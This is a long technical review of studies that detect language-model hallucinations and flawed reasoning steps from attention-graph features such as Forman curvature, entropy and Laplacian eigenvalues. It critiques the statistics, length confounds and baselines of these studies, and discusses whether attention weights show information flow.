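A language model hallucinates when it gives a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. Jalilifard and colleagues compared the attention graphs of hallucinated and correct answers in four models. In two of the models, most of the heads they examined had lower Forman curvature for hallucinated answers. In the other two, this pattern was clear only in the last layer. Differences in answer length could explain at least part of the curvature result. The hallucination detector they built does not use curvature.

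The four models were Mistral 7B, LLaMA 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, which is larger and writes out intermediate reasoning. Each model answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and the 3,610 questions of NQ-Open, which come from Google searches. They answered at two sampling temperatures, 0.1 and 1.0, where the higher temperature makes the choice of words more random.

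GPT-4 labelled the answers as hallucinated or not. In a manual check of 100 prompts, its labels were right for 92% of LLaMA's answers, 91% of Phi-4's, 88% of Mistral's and 87% of Qwen3's. The human checkers counted an answer as hallucinated if any part was wrong, but GPT-4 sometimes accepted an answer that began correctly and later added a false detail. Longer answers have more room for such details, so labelling errors may depend on length.

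### The curvature comparison

For an edge from token *u* to token *v*, the curvature formula can be written as

$$F(u,v) = w_u + w_v - w_u\sum_{z \ne v}\sqrt{\frac{a_{uv}}{a_{uz}}} - w_v\sum_{y}\sqrt{\frac{a_{uv}}{a_{vy}}}.$$

Here $a_{uv}$ is the attention *u* gives to *v*, and $w_u$ is the total attention *u* gives to other tokens. The first sum is over the other tokens *u* attends to, and the second over the tokens *v* attends to. Together the two sums form the penalty.

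In the example text "The cat sat down", the edge from "down" to "The" has an attention of 0.4 and a curvature of −1.7, while the edge from "down" to "cat" has an attention of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.3. Low curvature therefore marks a strong edge with weak edges around it. The formula does not depend on whether the edge's two tokens are also connected through a third token, although Jalilifard and colleagues describe its penalty as measuring such triangular connections.

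On NQ-Open, most heads in the last five layers of LLaMA and Mistral had lower mean curvature for hallucinated answers. In Phi-4 and Qwen3, this was true of most heads only in the last of these layers.

The significance tests are one-sided and the p-values are uncorrected. LLaMA has 160 heads in its last five layers, so about eight would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Many more heads than that show the pattern, but they all process the same answers, so a single difference between the two groups of answers could shift most of them together. The paper gives no AUC for curvature, so it is unclear how well curvature separates individual answers.

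### What the detector measures

Calculating the full penalty is slow for long texts, so Jalilifard and colleagues replaced curvature with two cheaper quantities. The first, which they call outgoingness, is what remains of the formula without the penalty:

$$\text{Outgoingness}(u,v) = w_u + w_v.$$

This can be simplified further. Each row of an attention matrix sums to one. If the graph includes self-loops, $w_u$ is always 1 and every edge has an outgoingness of 2, which would be useless for detection. Without self-loops, $w_u = 1 - a_{uu}$, so

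$$\text{Outgoingness}(u,v) = 2 - a_{uu} - a_{vv}.$$

Outgoingness depends only on how much the two tokens attend to themselves. In the example, "sat" and "down" each have a self-attention of 0.2, so the edge between them has an outgoingness of 1.6. That value would be the same whether the rest of the attention from "down" went entirely to "The" or was spread evenly over the earlier tokens. Outgoingness therefore can't be used to detect a bottleneck between tokens.

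The second quantity is the joint entropy of a head's attention, which is high when the attention is spread over many pairs of tokens. For each head, the detector uses this entropy and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of outgoingness. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled answers, combines these numbers across all heads and layers.

Jalilifard and colleagues compared the probe with two existing methods. One uses eigenvalues of a matrix derived from attention. The other, EigenScore, generates several answers to the same question and measures how much the model's internal representations differ between them. The table gives each method's AUC in percent, so 50 is chance. The first number in each cell is for temperature 0.1 and the second is for 1.0.

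| Benchmark and model | Laplacian eigenvalues | EigenScore | Outgoingness and entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA, LLaMA | 80.5 / 78.3 | 83.8 / 80.2 | 85.3 / 80.7 |
| TruthfulQA, Phi-4 | 78.4 / 74.5 | 81.6 / 79.8 | 81.8 / 84.0 |
| TruthfulQA, Mistral | 78.8 / 73.2 | 81.7 / 75.4 | 80.0 / 78.0 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3 | 77.4 / 75.2 | 72.2 / 69.4 | 80.2 / 73.5 |
| NQ-Open, LLaMA | 75.7 / 76.2 | 71.5 / 71.2 | 79.3 / 80.5 |
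| NQ-Open, Phi-4 | 80.3 / 83.6 | 81.7 / 84.1 | 82.0 / 84.5 |
| NQ-Open, Mistral | 77.1 / 76.4 | 79.5 / 79.6 | 79.8 / 77.3 |
| NQ-Open, Qwen3 | 76.2 / 78.5 | 71.7 / 73.6 | 78.0 / 81.7 |

The new features beat both baselines in 13 of the 16 settings. The paper reports an average improvement of about 3.4 points, but these base features beat the better baseline in each setting by an average of only 1.3 points. In four of the 13 wins, the lead is below 0.4 points.

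Jalilifard and colleagues report no error bars. Their set-up follows an earlier study that reserved a fifth of the questions for testing. If they did the same, the TruthfulQA test set has about 160 questions, and an AUC near 80 on so few questions has a standard error of at least 3 points. Comparing methods on the same questions removes some of this noise, but a lead of a few tenths of a point is still weak evidence that one method is better.

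The baselines may also be weaker than they could be. EigenScore normally varies the wording of the question, but this version did not. It also needs no labelled answers, whereas the probe is trained on them. For the Laplacian method, *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* originally reported 82.7 on NQ-Open and 82.9 on TruthfulQA for the same LLaMA model at temperature 1.0. Both figures are higher than those of the new features, but GPT-4o mini labelled the answers in that study, so they aren't directly comparable.

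Most of the detector's performance comes from self-attention. Using only the 10th percentile of outgoingness for each head, the detector reaches an average AUC of 78.1 over the 16 settings, compared with 80.4 for all the base features and about 77.4 for each baseline. Adding the entropy raises the average by about 1.1 points.

Jalilifard and colleagues also tested adding each head's mean self-attention to isolate its contribution. The average gain was less than half a point. Outgoingness already contains self-attention, so the small gain doesn't show that self-attention matters little.

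Entropy can also work well without outgoingness. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) trained a probe on one number per head, the average of log *T* − *H* over the answer's tokens. *H* is the entropy of a token's attention, and *T* is the number of tokens it can attend to. This number is zero when attention is perfectly even and rises as attention becomes more concentrated. On TriviaQA, the probe reached an AUC of 83.5 with a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

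The late layers contributed little to that result. In separate tests on TriviaQA, van Dijk found that leaving out the late layers raised the AUC from 85.8 to 86.2, while leaving out the middle layers lowered it to 84.4. These changes are small, but they suggest that the last five layers, where Jalilifard and colleagues measured curvature, may not be the most informative.

### More diffuse attention, yet lower curvature

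Jalilifard and colleagues justify using entropy in place of the penalty by arguing that perfectly even attention maximises entropy and minimises the penalty. If higher entropy always meant a lower penalty, more diffuse attention would mean higher curvature. But in LLaMA and Mistral, hallucinated answers had more diffuse attention and lower curvature.

The argument is correct for the part of the penalty that compares edges from the same token. Two such edges with attention *a* and *b* contribute the token's weight times $\sqrt{a/b} + \sqrt{b/a}$, a sum that is at least 2 and equals 2 only if *a* = *b*. But this shows only that entropy is highest where the penalty is lowest, and away from that point both can rise together.

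Suppose a token divides its attention among three others:

| Attention weights | Entropy | Sum of the pairwise contributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 11 |
| 0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001 | 0.70 | 47 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 6 |

The second row has higher entropy than the first, yet its penalty is more than four times as large, because one very small weight barely affects entropy but accounts for most of the penalty. Softmax produces many tiny weights in a long text, so a head's mean curvature may depend largely on attention that carries almost no information.

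Length is another possible explanation. As a text grows, Forman curvature tends to fall and entropy tends to rise. If the token in the last row attended evenly to four others instead of three, its entropy would rise from 1.10 to 1.39. Outgoingness also tends to rise, because each token's attention to itself shrinks as it has more tokens to attend to.

Hallucinated answers from LLaMA and Mistral differed from correct ones in all three of these ways. If the hallucinated answers were longer, their length alone would explain the direction of the differences, without a bottleneck.

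### Did the study control for answer length?

Jalilifard and colleagues report no comparison between hallucinated and correct answers of the same length. They describe their features as independent of response length, but this is true only of the number of features. Every answer produces four features per head, and their values can still change with length.

This matters because hallucinated answers tend to be longer in at least some of the same conditions. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined answers from LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on several benchmarks, including NQ-Open, and found that wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. On NQ-Open, the length of a single answer gave an AUC of 68.6 for LLaMA and 66.4 for Mistral. Outgoingness and entropy reached AUCs between 77 and 81 for the same models and benchmark, so length probably doesn't account for everything the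 detector picks up, but it could account for a large part.

The problem also affects EigenScore, one of the baselines. *The Illusion of Progress* found that its correlation with answer length was 0.83 for LLaMA and 0.89 for Mistral.

How well answer length predicts correctness depends on the data. On TriviaQA, van Dijk found it close to useless with a small LLaMA model, while *The Illusion of Progress* obtained 64.0 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 72.9 for Mistral. Prompt length may matter too. When the prompt is long, as in the study whose set-up Jalilifard and colleagues followed, the answer makes up only a small part of the attention graph. Answer length would then have little effect on mean curvature, but the difference between the two groups of answers might be equally small.

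Answer length would be easy to control for. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted answers into four equal groups by length and calculated its detector's AUC within each. The AUCs ranged from 95.5 to 98.0, so the detector was not just separating long answers from short ones. The AUC was lower, at 86.5, in the longest tenth of answers, though that group had only 31 answers. The same test on mean curvature would show whether the difference remains among answers of similar length.

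Length is a less likely explanation for Phi-4 and Qwen3. Their hallucinated answers had more self-attention in most heads, especially in the later layers, and no noticeable change in entropy. Longer answers would tend to have less self-attention. However, this difference in self-attention may have nothing to do with bottlenecks.

### One name for opposite patterns

The four models showed two opposite patterns when they hallucinated, but Jalilifard and colleagues conclude that all four show "impaired context sharing." In Phi-4 and Qwen3, tokens in hallucinated answers attended more to themselves, while in LLaMA and Mistral most heads showed the reverse, though less significantly. The paper says that high outgoingness indicates broader sharing of context, yet it treats the higher outgoingness of LLaMA's hallucinated answers as a sign of impaired sharing.

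Jalilifard and colleagues suggest that both extremes may be harmful, since a token needs to balance its own content with that of other tokens. If so, neither high nor low outgoingness is a warning sign in general, and each model needs its own labelled answers to determine which direction matters.

They also acknowledge several limits:

- **Knowledge gaps.** The method can't tell whether a model failed to use the context or never knew the answer. Most questions in these benchmarks test what a model remembers from training, so there may be no relevant information earlier in the text for a bottleneck to block.
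- **Attention sinks.** Sinks occur even when a model works normally, and they can look like a bottleneck.
- **Reasoning models.** They report a significant drop in performance on Qwen3 and suggest that its explicit reasoning steps may be the cause. The results support this only weakly. Qwen3's average AUC is 78.4, compared with 78.8 for Mistral, and its only score well below the others' is on TruthfulQA at temperature 1.0.
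- **Short answers.** They tested only short answers to single questions in English, so the features might behave differently in long documents, conversations or the work of agents.

Phi-4 has about twice as many parameters as LLaMA and Mistral, but its design also differs, so the study can't show whether size explains its different pattern.

### Detectors based on Laplacian eigenvalues

Other detectors also treat attention as a graph, and some count indirect connections or learn from individual edges. LapEigvals, the Laplacian method in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, is based on the hypothesis that bottlenecks disturb the flow of information and lead to hallucination. For each head, it calculates a matrix $L = D - A$, where *A* is the attention matrix. Each diagonal entry of *D* is the average attention a token receives from itself and all later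 tokens.

Finding eigenvalues usually takes a lot of computation, but under a causal mask *L* has only zeros above its diagonal. Its eigenvalues are then the diagonal entries themselves:

$$\lambda_i = (\text{average attention received by } i) - a_{ii}.$$

In "The cat sat down", "sat" receives attention of 0.2 from itself and 0.3 from "down", an average of 0.25. Subtracting its self-attention of 0.2 gives an eigenvalue of 0.05. "The" receives 0.575 on average and has a self-attention of 1, so its eigenvalue is −0.425. The last token's eigenvalue is always 0.

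Despite the name, these eigenvalues provide little information about bottlenecks. Each one depends on only one column of the attention matrix, unlike the spectral gap of an undirected graph. If two later tokens swapped the amounts of attention they give to "cat", its eigenvalue would stay the same.

LapEigvals takes up to 100 of the largest eigenvalues from each head, compresses them and trains a linear probe on the result. A text must have at least as many tokens as eigenvalues used, which is a problem for short texts.

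The study also tested the eigenvalues of the attention matrix itself. These are again the diagonal entries, so in effect this version uses only self-attention. The AUCs for LLaMA 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0 were:

| Benchmark | Self-attention only | LapEigvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoQA | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| HaluEval | 81.9 | 87.4 |
| NQ-Open | 79.0 | 82.7 |
| SQuAD | 76.8 | 79.1 |
| TriviaQA | 84.3 | 88.9 |
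| TruthfulQA | 83.3 | 82.9 |

Knowing how much attention tokens receive improved the AUC on five of the six benchmarks, by 2 to 6 points. But self-attention alone accounted for most of the improvement, as it did for outgoingness.

### TOHA and the connection to the prompt

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev et al., 2026) introduced TOHA, a method for detecting hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Here a hallucination is an answer that the documents do not support, so failure to use the context is a more plausible cause than it is for wrong answers to trivia questions.

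TOHA divides the attention graph into prompt tokens and response tokens, with stronger attention making an edge shorter. It then finds the minimum spanning forest, the set of edges with the smallest total length that attaches every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. The greater this total length, the more weakly the response is connected to the prompt.

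Suppose the first response token gives 0.7 of its attention to a word in the prompt, and the second gives only 0.1 to any prompt word but 0.6 to the first response token. If the length of an edge is 1 minus its attention, the shortest way to connect both response tokens to the prompt uses edges of length 0.3 and 0.4, for a total of 0.7. Linking the second token directly to the prompt would raise the total to 1.2. Unlike Forman curvature, TOHA therefore takes indirect connections into account, but still only within a single layer.

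Bazarova and colleagues found that this divergence was higher for unsupported answers in specific heads, and that the pattern did not depend on the dataset. This is useful because TOHA needs few labelled examples. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, TOHA had an AUC of 71 with Mistral 7B, compared with 70 for two methods that sample several answers and 68 for EigenScore. Van Dijk, who quotes these figures, obtained 78 with his entropy-based probe on the same benchmark and model. He did not rerun the other methods, and his probe needs labelled answers to learn the weights of all its heads, so this does not prove that entropy is the better signal.

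*HalluZig* also uses topology but follows how the structure of the attention graph changes from layer to layer.

### CHARM and the value of the graph

CHARM, the graph neural network of Frasca and colleagues, learns which patterns of edges matter instead of relying on a fixed formula. Each edge carries its attention weights from all heads and layers, and each node carries its token's self-attention. A second version adds the model's activations, the internal representation of each token at a chosen layer.

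Frasca and colleagues tested CHARM on answers from Mistral 7B to questions about films, sentences that test gender bias (WinoBias) and mathematical problems. They also reran LapEigvals and trained probes on the activations alone. The AUCs were:

| Method | Films | WinoBias | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LapEigvals | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
| Activations alone (layer 24) | 77.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
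| CHARM, attention only | 80.3 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| CHARM, attention and activations | 79.7 | 77.8 | 80.8 |

When CHARM used only attention, it did clearly better than the activations on one of the three tasks and worse on the other two. Self-attention again competed well with more elaborate features. A probe trained only on the self-attention of the heads in layer 32 reached 73.0 on the film questions, about the same as LapEigvals, but it did worse on the other two tasks.

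Frasca and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether the arrangement of the edges matters. They removed all edges from the input and retrained the detector on the node information alone. The AUC fell from 75.4 to 70.8 for finding unsupported words in summaries of news articles, but only from 81.7 to 80.6 on the mathematical problems. The edges therefore helped much more when a model had to stay faithful to a given text than when it had to solve a problem.

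A detector may need very few edges. On a task of answering questions from documents, Frasca and colleagues kept only edges with attention above 0.5 in at least one head, which left 0.7% of the possible edges. Raising the threshold from their usual 0.05 lowered average precision, a measure that suits rare errors, only from 40.3 to 38.4. A detector can thus work without the very weak edges that strongly affect the curvature penalty.

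### What curvature adds

None of these comparisons isolates what curvature adds. LapEigvals, TOHA and CHARM do not use curvature as a feature, and Jalilifard and colleagues did not include it in their probe. CHARM's test without edges shows that relations between tokens can be informative, but a network that learns from a thousand attention weights per edge could be using much besides curvature.

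The missing experiment is to train a probe on each head's self-attention and entropy, plus the length of the prompt and answer, then add each head's mean curvature and see whether the AUC rises on new questions. Jalilifard and colleagues already have the labelled answers and the curvature values for the last five layers on NQ-Open, which would be enough for a first test.

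## Does curvature help to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution?

Kim and colleagues tested whether adding curvature to other signals from inside a language model helps classifiers, called verifiers, find the first mistake in a solution. They trained four kinds of verifier with and without curvature. All four scored higher on average with it, but only one improved by much. Curvature also helped more than two simpler summaries of the same attention weights. This is the best-controlled evidence so far that attention curvature has predictive value, although some of that value may come from text length and position.

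### The task and the score

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,400 step-by-step solutions that twelve open models wrote to school mathematics problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution or judged the whole solution correct. Up to five experts reviewed each solution, and the researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because no three experts agreed.

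Only the first mistake counts, because later steps are hard to judge. For example, a step that correctly doubles a wrong value of *x* is valid algebra but gives a wrong result. Checking only final answers would miss many mistakes. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 52% contained a wrong step in Omni-MATH, compared with 3.5% in GSM8K.

A verifier's score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of correct solutions in which it flags no step, and the share of wrong solutions in which the first step it flags is the one the experts marked. A verifier that never flags a step has accuracies of 1 and 0, so its score is 0. Suppose every solution has seven steps, any mistake is in the fourth, and a verifier flags each step at random with a probability of 15%. It would pass 32% of the correct solutions and locate 9% of the mistakes, for a score of 0.14.

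Kim and colleagues used the solutions from the seven models with at most 8 billion parameters, all from the Qwen and Llama families. Three of these models have no solutions in the two hardest datasets, which leaves 22 combinations of model and dataset, with 1,994 solutions and 14,906 steps. They trained separate verifiers for each combination on internal data from the model that wrote the solutions.

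The combinations are small, with 22 to 164 solutions each. Kim and colleagues divided each one into five parts, keeping solutions to the same problem together. They used three parts for training, one for choosing settings and one for testing, and rotated the roles so that every solution was tested. They repeated this with ten random divisions.

### What the verifiers receive

The curvature input for each layer is five quantiles (minimum, lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum) of the directed Forman curvature on a token's edges to earlier tokens. At the last token of a step, the maximum is nearly always 2, so it adds almost no information.

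The simplest verifier is a linear classifier applied to the last-layer representation of a step's final token. The second, the MLP probe, applies a small neural network to the same representation. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) developed this probe to predict whether an intermediate answer is correct. It worked well on models trained to reason at length but much worse on an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, and Kim and colleagues tested only ordinary models.

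The third verifier, ReProbe, is a small transformer that reads every token of a step. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 32,000 solutions. One version used the representations from all layers. On average over eight datasets, it found wrong steps slightly better than the best process reward model they tested, a separate 7-billion-parameter model that grades steps by reading the text. Kim and colleagues gave ReProbe only the last layer's representations and at most about 100 training solutions per combination.

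The fourth verifier is a linear classifier that reads spectral statistics of the attention graph, which Valentin Noël developed in a series of papers.

### Noël's spectral statistics

Noël makes the attention graph undirected by averaging the weights in the two directions, and combines the heads of each layer. If $W_{ij}$ is the resulting weight between tokens *i* and *j*, the Laplacian *L* has $-W_{ij}$ off the diagonal and each token's total weight to the others on it. The statistics combine this graph with the tokens' representations $x_i$:

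- The Dirichlet energy is the sum of $W_{ij}\|x_i - x_j\|^2$ over all pairs of tokens. It is high when tokens with strong attention between them have different representations. In "The cat sat down", the weight between "sat" and "down" is 0.15, so if their representations are 2 units apart, the pair adds 0.6.
- Smoothness is 1 minus the energy's share of its largest possible value.
- The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue of *L*. Like the spectral gap, it is small when the graph nearly splits in two.
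- The high-frequency energy ratio uses the eigenvectors of *L*, which are patterns over the tokens. Some vary gently along strong edges and others change abruptly. The ratio is the share of the representations that falls in the more abrupt half.
- Spectral entropy is high when the representations are spread evenly over all these patterns.

The Fiedler value is the only one that depends on attention alone. It also comes closest to measuring bottlenecks, because it is computed from a layer's whole graph.

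*A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Noël, 2025) first compared true and false statements, mostly in GPT-2 models. Contradictions such as "Two plus two equals seven" raised the high-frequency ratio in the last layer from about 0.13 to 0.21, but many other errors left it almost unchanged. A detector based on the Fiedler value classified 71 of 80 statements correctly, with thresholds tuned to each subject area. However, the direction of the effect varied between models. False statements had slightly higher Fiedler values than true ones in the GPT-2 models, but in Qwen2.5 7B they averaged 0.20, compared with 0.80 for true statements.

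*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) used the statistics to detect wrong tool calls, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. Smoothness in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B caught 213 of 217 wrong calls. But only 23.6% of the flagged calls were wrong, so the detector must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. Its AUC was 0.541, barely above chance. Combinations of several statistics did much better, with an AUC of 0.900 for Mistral 7B.

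Kim and colleagues build on *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026), which examined 454 formal mathematical proofs written for the proof checker Lean. In seven models, valid and invalid proofs differed by 2.1 to 3.3 standard deviations on the best statistic. A single threshold classified 83% to 86% of proofs correctly when the statistic, layer and threshold were chosen without using the test proofs. Always answering "invalid" would have been right about 57% of the time.

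These results are probably too favourable. People wrote all 154 of the originally valid proofs and language models wrote all 300 invalid ones, so the statistics could reflect who wrote a proof rather than whether it is valid. Noël then relabelled 33 to 51 proofs per model as valid because the spectral method had accepted them although Lean had not, so the method being tested influenced the labels used to score it. In a manual audit of 51 such proofs, about 65% had failed in Lean only for technical reasons, which leaves some of the new labels doubtful. The published tables also contain smoothness values above 1 and below 0, which the paper's formula can't produce.

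A control with 40 deliberately damaged human proofs is more convincing, because it keeps the authorship the same. Deleting steps or substituting wrong lemmas shifted the statistics of Llama 3.2 1B by about one standard deviation. For solutions in ordinary language, like those in ProcessBench, valid and invalid solutions differed by only 0.78 standard deviations. Accuracy was 68% on a balanced set, where guessing gives 50%.

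### What curvature added

Kim and colleagues also used two controls to test whether simpler attention features would help as much as curvature. One gives the verifier the same five quantiles of the negative logarithm of attention, which they use to calculate curvature. The other gives it three statistics per layer: how evenly a token spreads its attention, how concentrated the attention is, and how much goes to the first token. The table shows average scores, weighted by the number of solutions. The p-values compare curvature with the original input.

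| Verifier | Original input | With negative logs | With attention statistics | With curvature | Combinations improved by curvature | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReProbe | 0.293 | 0.307 | 0.310 | 0.347 | 18 of 22 | 0.0011 |
| Spectral | 0.326 | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.347 | 18 of 22 | < 0.001 |
| Linear | 0.183 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.191 | 14 of 22 | 0.044 |
| MLP probe | 0.299 | 0.303 | 0.302 | 0.304 | 13 of 22 | 0.483 |

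Curvature improved ReProbe by 0.054, about three times as much as the better control did. The gains ranged from 0.03 on GSM8K to 0.07 on MATH, and curvature beat both controls on all four datasets. For the MLP probe, curvature and negative logs were practically equal.

ReProbe may have gained the most because it receives curvature for every token of a step, while the other verifiers receive a single summary. Kim and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it. Giving ReProbe the same summary for every token could test it.

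This comparison is stricter than in earlier studies of attention curvature. Farzam et al. compared different models with one another, and Jalilifard and colleagues did not add curvature to their detector. Here, each verifier was tested with and without curvature, using the same data splits, random seeds and selection rules. The negative-log control adds as many inputs as curvature does, so the number of inputs alone can't explain ReProbe's larger gain.

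### How firm is the result?

Kim and colleagues present their comparison of curvature with the controls as descriptive and did not test whether curvature is significantly better. The p-values therefore support only the weaker claim that using curvature is better than not using it. They also did not adjust the p-values for running four tests. Multiplying each by four, a simple and strict correction, leaves the results for ReProbe and the spectral verifier significant but raises the linear classifier's p-value to 0.18.

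The 22 combinations are not independent, because different models solved some of the same problems. As a rough check, I averaged ReProbe's changes within each of the seven models. Six of the averages are positive, and only Qwen2 1.5B's is negative. The same kind of significance test on these seven averages gives a p-value of about 0.05, so I think ReProbe's gain is probably real but much less certain than the p-value of 0.0011 suggests.

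The small datasets add noise. For Qwen2 1.5B on GSM8K, only 4 of the 41 solutions are correct, and ReProbe's score fell from 0.372 to 0.232 with curvature. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on MATH, it rose from 0.100 to 0.327. The ten random divisions don't solve this problem because they reuse the same solutions.

The final score also depends on the threshold below which a verifier flags a step. Kim and colleagues chose this threshold using scores from the verifier's training solutions, and they acknowledge that it can overfit. A verifier usually separates right from wrong steps better in its training data than in new solutions, so the threshold may be wrong for new solutions. Curvature could raise the final score by making the threshold suit new solutions better, without improving how the verifier ranks steps. Reporting the AUC, which needs no threshold, would show whether the ranking improved.

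It is also unclear whether ReProbe would still benefit from curvature if it had more data and access to all layers. Ni and colleagues found that its performance kept improving as they added training solutions, so a feature that helps with 100 solutions may be redundant with 32,000.

### Could it be length and position?

Neither control rules out the possibility that curvature mainly gives the verifier information about position in the text, because directed Forman curvature changes with length and position even when attention has no pattern. If all edges had the same length, a token's lowest curvature quantile would give the length of the text so far, and its highest would give the token's distance from the end of the step.

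This information could help to find mistakes, because Zheng and colleagues found that many first mistakes come early in a solution and that wrong solutions tend to have more steps than correct ones. The controls contain less of this information. If attention is even, its negative logarithm grows only with the logarithm of a token's position and doesn't depend on how many tokens follow. Kim and colleagues also scale their measure of evenness to remove the effect of the number of tokens.

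The representations that ReProbe reads probably already contain some information about position, so position may explain only part of the gain. A third control could give the verifier the length of the text so far and each token's position in its step. If curvature still helped, the remaining gain would have to come from something other than length and position.

### Are the flagged steps bottlenecks?

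The experiment doesn't show that mistakes occur where information fails to get through, and Kim and colleagues warn against reading a negative value as a bottleneck or an error. They don't report whether wrong steps have lower or higher curvature than correct ones. A verifier with 160 curvature values per token can use any pattern among them, including high values or differences between layers. Quantiles don't identify edges, so flagging a step doesn't identify any missing information. To connect the result to bottlenecks, researchers would have to find low-curvature edges in wrong steps and test whether strengthening them corrects the mistake.

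### Is it useful in practice?

Even the best average score, 0.347, is low. A verifier would get about that score if it located 35% of mistakes and passed only 35% of correct solutions, raising false alarms in the rest.

Models that read the text have done much better. In Zheng and colleagues' 2024 tests, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 0.88 and a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 0.57. The scores aren't directly comparable, because they pooled the solutions from all models, but the gap is large. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the best result on ProcessBench came from a reward model trained on a large set of graded steps. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a system that reads a proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. The system reached an F1 score of 0.82, though on a different benchmark with harder proofs.

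Curvature is appealing because it is quick to compute and available as soon as a step is finished. Computing it adds about 18% to the time of the language model's forward pass, and including the values in a verifier's input then adds less than 0.1 milliseconds. A model could use the result to discard a suspicious step and try again before building on it, but Kim and colleagues have not tested this.

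They measured these times on random inputs, not during actual generation, and left out texts that were too long for the graphics card's memory. This excluded only 2% of steps but affected 12 of the 22 combinations. For the longest texts, calculating the curvature alone took up to 72 milliseconds and nearly 8 GB of memory. They also cut off each problem and its solution at a combined 2,048 tokens, so the experiment did not test the much longer solutions that reasoning models write.

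## Do attention weights show where information went?

An attention weight gives the share that one token's value vector has in another token's update. It does not measure how much information moved, and neither does any curvature computed from attention weights alone.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about this question before anyone had computed curvature on attention. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied recurrent networks that process a text word by word and then weigh the results in a single attention layer. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Neither was reliably true. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance was only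 0.37. In one negative review, the word "waste" received much of the attention, but weights that favoured "was" instead gave the same prediction.

The correlation rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately. This is probably because a recurrent network mixes neighbouring words before its attention layer, so a weight on the position of "waste" also applies to information from the words around it. Transformers mix tokens in every layer, so the problem should grow with depth.

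Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" how important inputs are to the model but is not a fail-safe indicator.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, one text at a time, in a network whose other parts had learned to work with the original weights. They also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one. In a stricter test, they trained whole networks to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but for equally close predictions, the attention could not differ from the original as much as in Jain and Wallace's experiment.

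They then used each network's attention to weight the words in a simpler model that processes every word in isolation. In detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes, the simpler model had an F1 score of 0.75 with the original attention, 0.70 with weights it learned itself, 0.50 with the deliberately different attention and 0.40 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter.

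Both papers can be right, because attention can help predict what matters in a text without faithfully showing how the model reached a particular answer. If transformers behave the same way, two models could make nearly all the same predictions and still have different attention weights, and therefore different curvature.

### What an attention weight leaves out

The value vector determines what an edge transfers. Suppose two models have the attention matrix of the earlier example, "The cat sat down", but different value vectors. In model A all value vectors have length 1. In model B the vector of "The" has length 0.1 and that of "cat" has length 6. The table shows what "down" receives from each earlier token, with the directed Forman curvature that Kim and colleagues use:

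| Source | Attention | Curvature | Length received, model A | Length received, model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| cat | 0.1 | −0.12 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| sat | 0.3 | −0.32 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Every curvature value is the same in both models, as it would be under any formula that uses only attention weights. But "The" contributes most in model A and least in model B. Adding the vectors' lengths still wouldn't be enough to show where information went, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out.

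Real models have differences of this size. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the vectors that each head adds up in BERT, an early Google language model. In the most variable head, the vectors' lengths before attention weighting ranged from about 1 to 12.7. The separator token received very high attention but contributed little, because its vector tended to be shortest where its attention was highest (a rank correlation of −0.69). Common words also had shorter vectors, while attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency.

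The residual connection is a second reason for caution. It adds the heads' output to the token's existing representation, and the attention weights sum to one however large or small that output is by comparison. Strong attention can therefore change a token's representation very little. The residual connection can also carry information that the token received in earlier layers to later layers without any attention edge.

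After attention, the MLP can amplify a faint trace of an earlier word or remove a strong one. A graph of attention weights doesn't show either change.

### Methods that follow whole routes

Attention rollout and attention flow, the path sum and the maximum flow of Abnar and Zuidema, at least connect the layers. To test them, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer without a causal mask to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, measured the effect on the prediction, and correlated the effects with each method's scores:

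| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
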